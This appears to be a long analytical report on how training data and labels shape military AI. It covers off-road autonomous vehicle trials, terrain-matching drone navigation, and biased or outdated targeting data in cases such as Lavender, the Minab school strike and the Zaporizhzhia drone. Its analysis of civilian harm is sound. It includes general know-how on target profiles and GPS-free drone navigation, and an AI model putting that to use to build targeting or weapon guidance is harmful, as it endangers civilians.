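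Ground that nobody drove on is ambiguous. A driver may have avoided a meadow because it was a bog, or because the track was shorter. Looking at the meadow may not reveal which, since *Contrastive Label Disambiguation for Self-Supervised Terrain Traversability Learning in Off-Road Environments* (2023) reports that passable and impassable ground can be very similar. Driven ground is known to be passable only for the vehicle that drove it. *ScaTE* (2022) shows that a compact car, a sport utility vehicle and a six-wheeled off-roader each need their own map of the same terrain. The tracks that Viswanath and colleagues used came from unknown vehicles.

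If engineers label all undriven ground impassable, the network learns to classify grass as passable where the vehicle drove and impassable a metre away. Positive-unlabelled learning treats undriven ground as unknown instead. Suppose engineers estimate that 400 of 1,000 undriven patches are passable, and the network classifies 500 of them as passable, along with 90 per cent of the driven patches. If it recognises passable ground equally well everywhere, 360 of the 500 are correct (90 per cent of 400). The other 140 are dangerous errors, which training then aims to reduce.

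But drivers choose easy ground. If the network recognises only 60 per cent of the passable patches that nobody drove on, 240 of the 500 are correct and 260 are dangerous errors. The method would then underestimate the dangerous errors by almost half.

Viswanath and colleagues use a correction of this kind to predict which corridors people drive along. They also found that the tracks reveal little about terrain. They compared 73 pairs of routes, each pair joining the same two points, with one route heavily used and the other rarely used. Their model gave each route a passability score from 0 to 1. When the scores were based only on tracks and mapped roads, the busy routes scored only 0.035 higher. The gap widened to 0.200 when they added targets based on slope, sudden changes in height and the strength of laser reflections, none of which depend on where people chose to drive.

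Other systems rely more heavily on the driver's judgement. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) compare the path their planner would take with the one a person took. Training raises the cost of ground that only the planner's path crossed and lowers the cost of ground that only the person's path crossed, so it assumes that the person's route was the best one nearby. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes that the driver always stayed on passable ground, so a rut is labelled passable even if the driver was lucky to get across it. The paper acknowledges that this assumption makes the labels somewhat subjective.

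### Field trials in 2025 and 2026

The system that relied on this last assumption drove 5.5 kilometres off-road at an average of 27 kilometres an hour. That is fast for autonomous off-road driving, but one successful drive gives little idea of how often the system fails.

Triest and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon and the company Field AI, compared four versions of their software on one full-size all-terrain vehicle, using a 1.4-kilometre course with snow, tall vegetation and man-made obstacles. A safety operator intervened when a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. Three of the versions could predict ground that the sensors had not yet detected. They learned to do this by comparing early views of a place with the complete map made after driving through it.

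| Version | Interventions | Of these, collisions | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned costs | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs, more cautious where uncertain | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |
| Costs from a hand-designed formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs, no prediction of unseen ground | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |

The cautious second version had the best safety results, but the counts are too small to rank the four versions. It needed one intervention, while the fourth version needed four. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least this favourable to the cautious version would still occur about 19 per cent of the time. The paper's summary gives 80 per cent fewer navigation errors and 5 per cent more speed, but its table shows 75 per cent fewer interventions and about 4 per cent more speed than the fourth version. The 80 per cent figure may come from counting collisions twice,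 since the interventions already include them.

The trial by Viswanath and colleagues, from Texas A&M University and the US Army Research Laboratory, gives firmer evidence. They tested a wheeled robot at up to 2 metres a second on two sites absent from the training data. On four routes, they compared a short-range planner alone with the same planner following waypoints from their long-range map. The planner needed 14 interventions alone, or one every 135 metres, and two with the map, or one every 876 metres. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally reliable. The team thought three further routes too dangerous for the short-range planner alone. Over all seven routes, the combined system needed eight interventions in 5.8 kilometres.

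Intervention rates from different trials are hard to compare because trials can define an intervention differently. Viswanath and colleagues counted interventions that followed obstacle encounters or large deviations from the route. In *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026), a vehicle also counts as failing if it takes a turn that would force it to double back, even if nothing is in its way.

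Military programmes have published bolder claims with less detail. Army Technology reported that an early experiment in RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, consisted of more than 55 driverless runs of roughly 4 to 11 miles at up to 25 miles an hour. DARPA held the last of eight experiments at Fort Irwin in California and announced on 14 January that testing had finished, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports DARPA's claim that the vehicles adapt to unfamiliar terrain in about a day, where earlier systems needed weeks of retraining. That would be a large improvement, though the vehicles could still fail before they adapt.

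The Army's assessment had been gloomier. After tests in 2024, Major General Glenn Dean said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", quoted in Military Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (2025). He added that the tests had used trails and unimproved roads, so they were not truly off-road. The Army then paid three companies $15.5 million to fit self-driving systems to infantry vehicles, and soldiers were due to evaluate them in May 2026.

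One of the three, Overland AI (2026), describes a month-long exercise in Louisiana in which four of its vehicles worked with an airborne brigade. They made an 8-kilometre supply run to a sniper team and moved a command post 12 kilometres. In a separate announcement, Overland AI (2026) reports that a prototype for the Marine Corps drove over mixed terrain for several hours without human intervention. Both accounts come from the seller. The first omits the number of interventions, and the second omits the distance and the number of attempts.

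Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) covers an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers operated crewed and robotic vehicles together in a simulation for two weeks. The soldiers coordinated well without becoming overloaded, but the simulated terrain contained only the hazards that programmers had included.

### Which failures came from the data

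The clearest data failure in these trials involved traffic cones, which were absent from the training data of Triest and colleagues. The ordinary learned version had no examples of cones, so it underestimated the danger and planned a path straight through them. The cautious version used the same learned costs but avoided the cones because its planning rule handled uncertainty differently. The network gives each patch of ground a range of possible costs. Suppose it gives an unfamiliar patch an 80 per cent chance of costing 1 and a 20 per cent chance of costing 10. The average is 2.8, so a planner that uses averages will choose this patch over familiar rough grass with a certain cost of 3. A planner that uses the worst fifth of the possibilities will count the unfamiliar patch as 10 and choose the grass.

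A new location alone seems to have mattered less than a new object. When Triest and colleagues tested their network on recordings from a second site that had contributed no training data, its planned paths matched the driver's almost as closely as in unseen parts of the main site. But two sites recorded with the same equipment are a mild test, and the team calls for trials in other environments.

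Training data can also make a robot too cautious. The robot in Texas sometimes went around lightly wooded corridors that a person would have driven through. Viswanath and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples of unusual but passable ground.

Other failures had little to do with the recordings. In Texas, the short-range planner steered the robot up an embankment and dangerously close to a lake because its sensors could not detect the flat passage on the far side. On another route, the robot came to a heap of sand that was missing from the map. It stopped, marked the spot as one to avoid and found a way round. The robot also drifted from its planned path because of steering control errors and last-moment detours around obstacles.

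Some problems were purely mechanical. When soldiers tested supply robots from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026, evaluators found that some lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to stay stable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. More training data would not stop a top-heavy robot from tipping over. *AlphaTruck* (2026), which describes a one-fifth-scale vehicle that drives itself at 6 to 10 metres a second, lists overheating and computing delays among the limits on reliability. At 10 metres a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second.

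If the vehicle logged everything, investigators can often find the cause of a failure by checking, in order, whether the sensors recorded the obstacle, whether the network marked it as something to avoid, whether the planned path avoided it, and whether the wheels followed that path. Only a failure at the second check suggests a problem with the training data, and even then the cause may be a software fault.

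### Flight without satellite navigation

Jamming can also make drones lose their way by blocking satellite signals. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U attack drone navigates without these signals by comparing live camera images with terrain photographs loaded before the flight, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Ukraine's Security Service says the drones in its Spiderweb attack on Russian airbases could switch to AI-guided flight along a planned route if they lost their signal. When a drone has no radio link, as was apparently true of the one that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, no pilot can correct its course.

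In the usual method, each picture is stored with its coordinates. The drone estimates its position from its speed, heading and time in the air, then searches the stored pictures around that position for the section that best matches its camera view. It takes that section's coordinates as its new estimate. Old data can cause errors because the network that compares the images may have been trained on the wrong conditions, or because the stored pictures may no longer match the ground.

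The account of the V2U gives no success rate, so the likely effects of season, snow and destruction must be inferred from the method. A harvest can reverse which of two neighbouring fields is darker, but it doesn't move the boundary between them. Snow covers farm tracks and field edges but usually leaves rivers and treelines visible. Shelling destroys buildings and leaves craters, so stored pictures probably go out of date fastest near the front. The earlier experiment with added fog, rain, snow and lighting changes suggests that training on altered images helps with some of these problems, but altered images can't show that a particular village has lost its church.

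When the drone finds no match, it has to rely on its own estimate of its position, and the error builds up. If that estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone may be 200 metres off after 10 kilometres and 400 metres off after 20. Doubling the distance quadruples the area it has to search and the number of similar-looking fields in it.

A false match is worse because the drone then starts its next search around the wrong position, where the correct picture may not be among the candidates. Some stored picture always resembles the camera view best, even if none shows the right place, so the software needs to reject any match below a minimum similarity.

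## Civilians mistaken for targets and civilians not detected

SIPRI describes two ways that bias in targeting software can harm civilians. In misidentification, the software misclassifies a civilian or a civilian building as a lawful target. In a failure to identify, it does not detect civilians who are present, so a commander who would have waited or chosen a smaller bomb goes ahead. Both can happen in one strike. For example, an army may bomb a house because of a wrong record about one resident, without knowing that nine other people are inside.

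SIPRI uses hypothetical cases, which 15 experts discussed at a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, to illustrate how dataset bias can harm civilians. Evidence about real strikes comes mostly from unnamed officials, leaked findings and wreckage, so it is much harder to tell which deaths biased data caused.

### Target profiles for people without uniforms

A target profile for a tank can describe its turret, tracks and gun, but a camera cannot show the membership of an armed group that makes a fighter in ordinary clothes a target. Developers have to rely on proxies, such as where he goes, whom he calls and what he carries. SIPRI's examples include using prepaid phone cards and moving in a group with weapons. Bruun and Bo point out that prepaid cards may also be common among migrant workers, and that men with rifles may be on their way to a hunt or a festival.

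Suppose that a profile flags everyone who has both traits, and that the two traits are unrelated within each group. The figures below are invented.

| Group | People | Use prepaid cards | Seen in an armed group | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters | 100 | 80% | 60% | 48 |
| Civilians in a hunting community | 900 | 80% | 20% | 144 |
| Other civilians | 9,000 | 30% | 1% | 27 |

The profile flags 219 people, of whom 48, or 22 per cent, are fighters. It flags 16 per cent of the hunting community but only 0.3 per cent of other civilians, so the community, which makes up 9 per cent of civilians, accounts for 84 per cent of the civilians flagged. The overall false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent does not show this disparity. Developers who tested the profile in the same district without the hunting community would find that 64 per cent of the people it flagged were fighters, and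 might think it accurate enough to use in a neighbouring district.

Profiles for buildings have the same weakness. The workshop considered loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, looking for weapons stores and temporary command centres. Both profiles relied on shape, layout, architectural style and building materials. A weapons store is military by nature, so some of its features may reflect its purpose. A command centre may have been a farmhouse a week earlier, and often the only outward sign of the change is people coming and going. Religious practice also brings people to and from buildings, and SIPRI warns that software without enough varied training data may mistake it for enemy activity. Some of the experts held that the more an assessment depends on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias.

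People with disabilities may behave in ways that the developers never recorded. According to SIPRI, software with little data on people with psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairments could interpret shouting or a lack of response as hostile. A deaf man who keeps walking after a warning, for example, could be mistaken for a threat.

Software needs a proxy for surrender too, and the danger here is that it fails to recognize someone who is surrendering. The workshop's munition was programmed to spare anyone who held both arms above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender differently in different cultures, and a wounded fighter may be unable to raise his arms. Surrender is also rare among the things soldiers do, so even a large archive may contain few examples of it.

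The proxies in these profiles are older than AI, as SIPRI accepts. Soldiers have long judged strangers by their clothes, their company and what they carry. But an analyst who knows the district can disregard rifles carried on the day of a festival, while software gives them the same weight as on any other day unless someone has supplied information about the festival.

### Training labels based on assumptions

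Being a man of fighting age is one of the crudest proxies for being a combatant, and using it requires no software. Suppose a town has 100 fighters, all men between 18 and 45, and 1,900 other men in that age range. The rule identifies every fighter, which may appeal to a commander who worries about missing one, but it is wrong about 95 per cent of the men it covers.

The rule does more damage if an army also uses it to record its strikes. If soldiers record every dead man of fighting age as an enemy unless someone proves otherwise, the archive will list very few men as civilians. A model trained on it will learn that age and sex predict combatant status almost perfectly. Testing the model on the same archive would not expose the error, as with inflatable tanks labelled as real ones.

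A proxy in a target profile is written down, so a lawyer can object to it. A proxy label is harder to notice because the finished software outputs the word "combatant" and a score, and the user cannot tell that the label behind them was an assumption. The assumption can also come from outside the military. SIPRI considers the case of software trained on public images in which more of the terrorists are dark-skinned than white because of skewed media coverage. Such software may be more likely to mark black people as threats.

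SIPRI also mentions that a weapon trained only on images of male combatants may fail to recognise female combatants. It sets this case aside because missing a lawful target poses no humanitarian risk. That is true for female combatants, but the same training data may well make the software more likely to mistake civilian men for combatants. If so, civilian men would face most of the false positives when an army relied on the software.

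### The people used to train Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of Israeli strikes in Gaza conducted with Local Call, gives a detailed account of such labels in a real targeting system. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned from data on known operatives and then looked for similar people in the rest of the population. At its peak, according to the officers, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

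A +972 source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He objected that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, neither of whom he considered militants, and that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians when the army ran it on everyone else. A rescue worker's phone probably shows calls at all hours, contact with officials and visits to places that have just been bombed. If developers label that pattern "operative", the software will tend to rate ambulance drivers and municipal engineers highly too.

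A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, recommends building a machine much like Lavender. Its suggested signs of a militant include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. It is unclear whether Lavender used these signs. If it did, the war would have made them less informative, because signs that might have distinguished a few people in 2022 would then have applied to most people in Gaza. Almost everyone had to leave home, and one of the officers said that Palestinians "change phones all the time" in war.

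### What the 90 per cent figure covers

About two weeks into the war, according to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged 90 per cent to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked by the program would have had no such affiliation. That would be about one in 600 of the unaffiliated people in Gaza, so a very low false-positive rate can still put thousands of people on a list.

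What the checkers counted as correct matters more than the size of the sample. With 300 names, a result of 90 per cent would put the true share between about 86 and 93 per cent. But the checkers were looking for affiliation with Hamas, and if they used the term as loosely as the training team reportedly did, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as correct. Suppose that 30 of the 270 people judged correct were rescue workers or police. Only 240 of the 300, or 80 per cent, would then be fighters, and the expected number of errors among the 37,000 would double to 7,400.

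The figure also applies only to the threshold used when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition of an operative was broader, he said, the machine brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". People just below the old threshold resemble known militants less than people above it, so the share of errors among them is probably higher. If the first 20,000 names were 90 per cent right and the next 17,000 were 70 per cent right, the whole list would be 81 per cent right.

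The officers said that before a strike on a supposed junior militant, the only remaining check on the target's identity was to confirm that he was a man. This took about 20 seconds and sometimes meant listening to the target's voice. The reasoning was that the military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong and 30 of those belonged to women, the check would remove the 30 and leave 70 errors among 970 names, or about 7 per cent, all of them men. The check used sex as a proxy for combatant status, so it could not protect a civilian man whom the program had marked. Women were still at risk because, according to the officers, the army usually bombed these men at home with their families.

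### How far the evidence on Lavender goes

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a reply to the Guardian, they deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They say the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. They also say their directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

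The denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. +972 obtained footage and slides from the lecture. The officer described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that the military sets, and said it had found commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. He also stressed that humans make the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that Israel had built such software, but it does not show how officers used it after October 2023. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

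Later reporting supports the officers' account of the pace. An NZ Herald article based on interviews with more than a dozen people reports that the Israeli military greatly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept. Some people familiar with its practices argue that automation enabled this by making it easy to generate many targets quickly. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that if the reviews were as short as the officers claim, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and analyst fatigue.

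The claim about the training data has weaker support because only one of +972's sources makes it. It is plausible, and B.'s remark about civil defence staff and police is consistent with it. But B. blamed a broader definition of an operative, not the training. Outsiders would need to see the training labels to tell the two explanations apart. The officers also told +972 that the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers by the time of the article, so the account describes the early weeks of the war rather than current practice.

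### Labels that were once true

Even if the software only retrieves records, as the IDF says, those records can be out of date. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. The record linking the number to the militant had been correct when it was made. Another officer asked whether a person who had left Hamas still counted as an operative. In both cases the facts changed after the person was labelled, and nothing in the data would show the change.

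In the deadliest known case of an expired label, a missile struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran. US intelligence still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports nearly 200 dead, an estimated 120 of them children.

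The label had once been accurate, because the school building used to stand inside the Guards' compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was walled off from the compound at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A playground and sports markings also appeared. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted the changes in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the United States uses to develop targets. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years but did not update the database.

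The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Imagery from about 2019 should already have shown the wall, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Someone also had to compare the imagery with the database record and correct the record.

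How much AI contributed is disputed. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, but people familiar with it have described the findings to reporters. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, which retells a Washington Post report, lists excessive reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. Staff at US Central Command apparently expected the Maven Smart System to identify stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. According to Military Times, former military officials had earlier blamed people rather than AI because people had supplied the stale data. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame.

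The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* seems to give the fairest reading in saying that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. The wrong label was in a reference database that software looks up during use, and there is no sign that it came from any model's training data. Retraining Maven would not have corrected it. But the users' mistake resembles automation bias, since they seem to have trusted the system to catch an error that, according to its maker, it was not responsible for catching.

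Outdated labels accumulate at a predictable rate even when the date of each change is unknown. If, hypothetically, 2 per cent of sites changed use each year, 13 per cent of a set of records would be wrong after seven years and 33 per cent after twenty. These ages are realistic, since The Decoder reports that some of the target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. At that rate, an army that struck 1,000 sites from seven-year-old records would hit about 130 whose use had changed. Many of those would be empty or still military, but some would be in civilian use. Checking the software's output against the same outdated database would not reveal these errors.

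### Civilians whom the software misses

Software that estimates how many civilians are near a target can lead to a death without marking anyone as an enemy. Participants in SIPRI's workshop discussed a decision-support system that made such estimates and recommended which weapon to use. Bruun and Bo warn that if the system's training data contain too few people in wheelchairs, it may not detect them. The commander then weighs the attack against a civilian count that is too low, and the law requires that weighing to be reasonable.

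Some estimates of how many civilians are present do not use cameras. SIPRI mentions phone activity as a proxy, which fails where few people have phones. Suppose engineers develop a method in a city where 90 per cent of residents carry a phone, so the software divides the number of active phones by 0.9. In a poor district, a building has 30 residents but only 12 phones, so the software estimates 13 people. If the commander's limit for the strike is 15 civilians, the attack can go ahead even though the building holds twice that many. Small children, the very poor and the old are the most likely to be missing from the count.

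War also makes population data out of date. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. If a detector missed 5 per cent of people without disabilities and 25 per cent of people with them, that increase would raise its overall miss rate from 8.2 to 11 per cent. People with disabilities would go from about half of those missed to more than two thirds. This example overstates the effect for a camera-based detector, because many disabilities are not visible and many others do not make a person harder to detect. The higher share may matter more for software that predicts how quickly people can leave a building.

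Bias can affect the choice of weapon even when civilians are counted correctly. SIPRI gives the example of software that predicts a weapon's effects by modelling every body as male. Blast and fragments affect children and pregnant women differently than men, so a weapon that seems acceptable when everyone on a street is modelled as an adult man may not be acceptable for the people who live there.

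+972 reports that automated software in Gaza miscalculated the number of non-combatants in each household. B. said that in the first week after 7 October officers did not really count the people in a house, because they could not tell whether the residents were at home. This limits how much better detectors could help, because the army, according to the officers, mostly struck these targets indoors at night, and neither a daylight nor an infrared camera can count a family asleep under a concrete roof. The estimate has to come from records and phones, so the labels in those records matter more than the quality of the images.

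Failures to detect civilians are hard to discover afterwards because the software has no entry for a person it missed, whereas a false alert leaves a record of the time, place and score that investigators can examine. To find a missed civilian, investigators have to establish who was in the building and compare that with the estimate made before the strike, which requires access to both the site and the attacker's files. Documented cases of misidentification may therefore outnumber documented failures to detect civilians even if both errors are equally common.

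### People seen from above and in infrared

A detector trained on street-level pictures may have different weaknesses when used from the air, partly because the size of people in the image changes. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a standing adult seen from directly above fills about 15 pixels (5 by 3), while a small child fills about 6 (3 by 2). A detector that misses children from a car because they are small will probably do worse from a drone. Tilting the camera makes both fill more pixels, but a 1.7-metre adult still covers more of the image than a 1-metre child.

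From above, a wheelchair and its user cover roughly 7 by 11 pixels, more than a standing adult, so a detector that misses them does so because their outline is unfamiliar. It may classify them as a cart or a small vehicle. A sharper camera would help with the child but might do little for the wheelchair user unless developers also added examples of wheelchair users to the training data.

Infrared probably reduces some gaps in detection between groups of people and leaves others. A thermal camera records heat from surfaces, so skin colour should matter much less than in daylight pictures. Age and posture still matter because they change the size and shape of the warm area. On a hot afternoon the ground can be as warm as skin, which makes everyone harder to detect. A blanket hides much of a person's heat, which is a particular danger for the wounded and for families sleeping in the open.

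These inferences from geometry and physics do not give the size of any gap, which has to be measured. A low overall miss rate does not show that a gap is small, because children and wheelchair users may make up only a small part of the test set, as snow did in the earlier example.

The threshold also creates a conflict if an army uses the same detections to propose targets and to estimate how many civilians are nearby. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 helps protect civilians from being misidentified as targets, but it also removes everyone who scored between 0.6 and 0.8 from the commander's civilian estimate. The people removed are likely to be those who look least like the training examples.

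### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that AI had been guiding the drone, and other outlets' accounts rest on its investigation. According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, was to pick the exact target on arrival.

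The evidence that no pilot was in control is fairly strong but indirect. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises it, reporting that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and that the group of about six that included the fatal one emitted no radio signals. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia Is Testing a New AI Weapon. There Are First Victims") points out that a missing antenna alone proves little, since a drone could also follow a programmed route. The code is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian experts could read it on the unencrypted onboard computer and say it showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

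Reporters saw two largely intact drones with the same kind of computer, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she makes this conditional on the findings being confirmed. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, from Tom's Hardware, omits that condition.

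Biased training data could explain only part of how this death happened. People decided that propane tanks at petrol stations were worth attacking, and operators chose this station. Rzeczpospolita reports that, according to local services, the Russians also aimed at fuel pumps and petrol stations. A larger or better-labelled set of tank images would not have made that choice safer, because a drone with a perfect detector would still have flown into a gas tank at a place where civilians buy fuel, and it might have killed more people.

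It is not known whether the software recognised a tank. It may have found the right tank and flown straight towards it with a building in the way, mistaken something on the building for a tank, or recognised nothing before the crash. Only the second would be the kind of misidentification SIPRI describes, and only if it resulted from a systematic fault in the data. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that the software had been "trained in virtual reality", which suggests synthetic data. If he is right, the simulated tanks may have differed from real ones, but his remark does not show that they did or that any difference affected this flight.

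According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering below. The aircraft was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that cannot hover or turn in place like a quadcopter. It may have had no obstacle-avoidance software. It may also have turned too late, drifted off course because of wind or outdated terrain images, or flown with a damaged control surface. The training data would be at fault if the drone had an obstacle detector that was trained without examples of similar buildings. No published evidence points to that, and no published account blames the dataset for any part of the strike.

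The camera frames and a log of what the software detected in the last seconds would largely explain why the drone hit the wall. The published descriptions of the recovered computers mention terrain images and code. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are using such flights to find and correct errors. They may learn the cause from the next crash, but correcting that fault would only make the drone more likely to reach the tanks.

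SIPRI's two routes do not describe these deaths well. The software was searching for tanks. As far as anyone has reported, it neither mistook the three people for targets nor overlooked them because people like them were missing from its training data. Better training images of people would have made no difference unless the code contained a category for people and a rule to break off the attack when it detected them.

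## Better data, testing and limits built into the software

Each technical safeguard prevents only certain failures. More pictures of snow would not have corrected the outdated record of the school in Minab, and better labels would not have kept the drone in Zaporizhzhia from hitting the building. An army that pays for a safeguard needs to know which error it reduces and how good the evidence is that it works in the field.

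### Choosing data for an unknown war

Most advice starts with representative data. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive better known as JSP 936, calls for data that represents a system's "operational design domain", the range of conditions in which the system has shown acceptable performance. The data should be relevant to that domain, cover all of it with real-world proportions in mind, contain enough examples of each category and accurately reflect the real application. For instance, training images should come from sensors like those on the finished weapon.

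These aims can conflict. Missile launchers are so rare that a collection in realistic proportions would contain hardly any, so the directive allows developers to over-represent rare categories if they need to. But over-representation distorts the scores. Suppose launchers make up half the vehicles in the training data but only one in 100 on the road below the drone. If a score of 0.9 is well calibrated for the training data, it means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle there is a launcher. On the road, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 per cent. Correcting the score takes one line of code, but it requires an estimate of how common launchers are on that road, which the crew may not have.

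Before a war, developers cannot know how often each season, terrain or sensor will appear in it, but they can include every likely one in the data and correct for the proportions later. Corso and colleagues describe a civilian routine in which developers train a prototype on a pilot dataset, see where it fails and collect more data for those cases. This suits a phone app, whose users report problems within hours. An army at peace gets few such reports, so it has to look for failures by testing the software in the places where it may fight, as the Maven team did in the Philippines. These trials expose the software to the local terrain and light, but probably to few of the enemy's vehicles.

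More varied data usually help, though they did not stop the radar networks described earlier from learning the background.

### Civilian data and surveillance

Collecting more data is the obvious remedy when software fails to recognise wheelchair users or mistakes hunters for fighters, but Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that this feeds mass surveillance. Checkpoints, phone networks and social media already supply personal data on whole populations, and military technology tends to spread to policing and border control. The campaign group also doubts that more data would improve accuracy, because large datasets often reproduce noise and errors of context. It cites Lavender as a case where more data produced many more potential targets instead of greater accuracy.

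The objection is much weaker for some kinds of data. A detector needs pictures of wheelchairs to recognise one from the air. A few hundred paid volunteers could provide these on a test range without giving their names or phone records, though they would have to be told that the pictures were for a weapon. A survey of phone ownership could correct the earlier phone-based estimate, which counted 13 people in a building that held 30. If the survey found that 40 per cent of people in the district had phones, the software would divide the 12 active phones by 0.4 and get 30.

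Profiles of behaviour, by contrast, require the surveillance that worries Privacy International. To learn that the men of one community carry rifles to a hunt, developers need records of where those men go and whom they meet. Even complete records would not show who belongs to an armed group. The objection therefore seems strong against building better profiles of people, but weak against training software to notice people so that an attack can spare them.

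The same software that detects people could later be used to hunt them, so limiting data collection is not enough. Privacy International asks states to restrict the categories, sources and uses of data, and to keep social-media and commercial data out of targeting unless clear legal safeguards exist. It does not think privacy-preserving technology has proved effective so far. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper by two UNIDIR researchers for the Canadian think tank CIGI, is more hopeful and lists such technology as a subject for research.

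### Testing whether synthetic data help

Synthetic images are meant to make up for the shortage of real images of rare targets. According to a 2023 UNIDIR primer, they can stand in for real data and shorten training, but also carry significant risks. JSP 936 advises developers to check how the AI itself responds to synthetic images, because it may rely on features a person would not notice.

A detector trained on both real and rendered images can learn to rely on signs of rendering. Suppose a developer has 50,000 real photographs of trucks and 5,000 rendered pictures of a launcher. If the rendered pictures have slightly smoother textures, smoothness predicts "launcher" perfectly in this dataset. The detector can then score almost 100 per cent on a random test split but misclassify every real launcher as a truck. The developer can weaken this shortcut by rendering trucks in the same landscapes,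 and can expose it by saving any real launcher photographs for the test.

To measure how much synthetic data help, engineers can train one detector on real images, one on synthetic images and one on both, then test all three on real images not used in training. If the detectors found 60, 45 and 72 per cent of the launchers respectively, adding the synthetic images would have raised the score from real images alone by 12 percentage points. If 400 more real photographs would have raised it by the same amount, the army could compare the cost of taking them with the cost of rendering the synthetic images.

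This experiment needs real pictures of the target, which the army lacks. The army can instead run it on one of its own vehicles and pretend that the vehicle is rare. The result will probably be too favourable, because engineers can measure their own vehicle but have to model the enemy's from parade footage.

### What a dataset record has to state

A dataset record, or provenance sheet, helps a user decide whether the data suit a purpose, but it does not improve the data. CIGI lists twelve questions for tracing data, including who collected them, why and by what methods, how others have processed and stored them, who owns them, which laws apply, and whether anyone has already trained a model on them.

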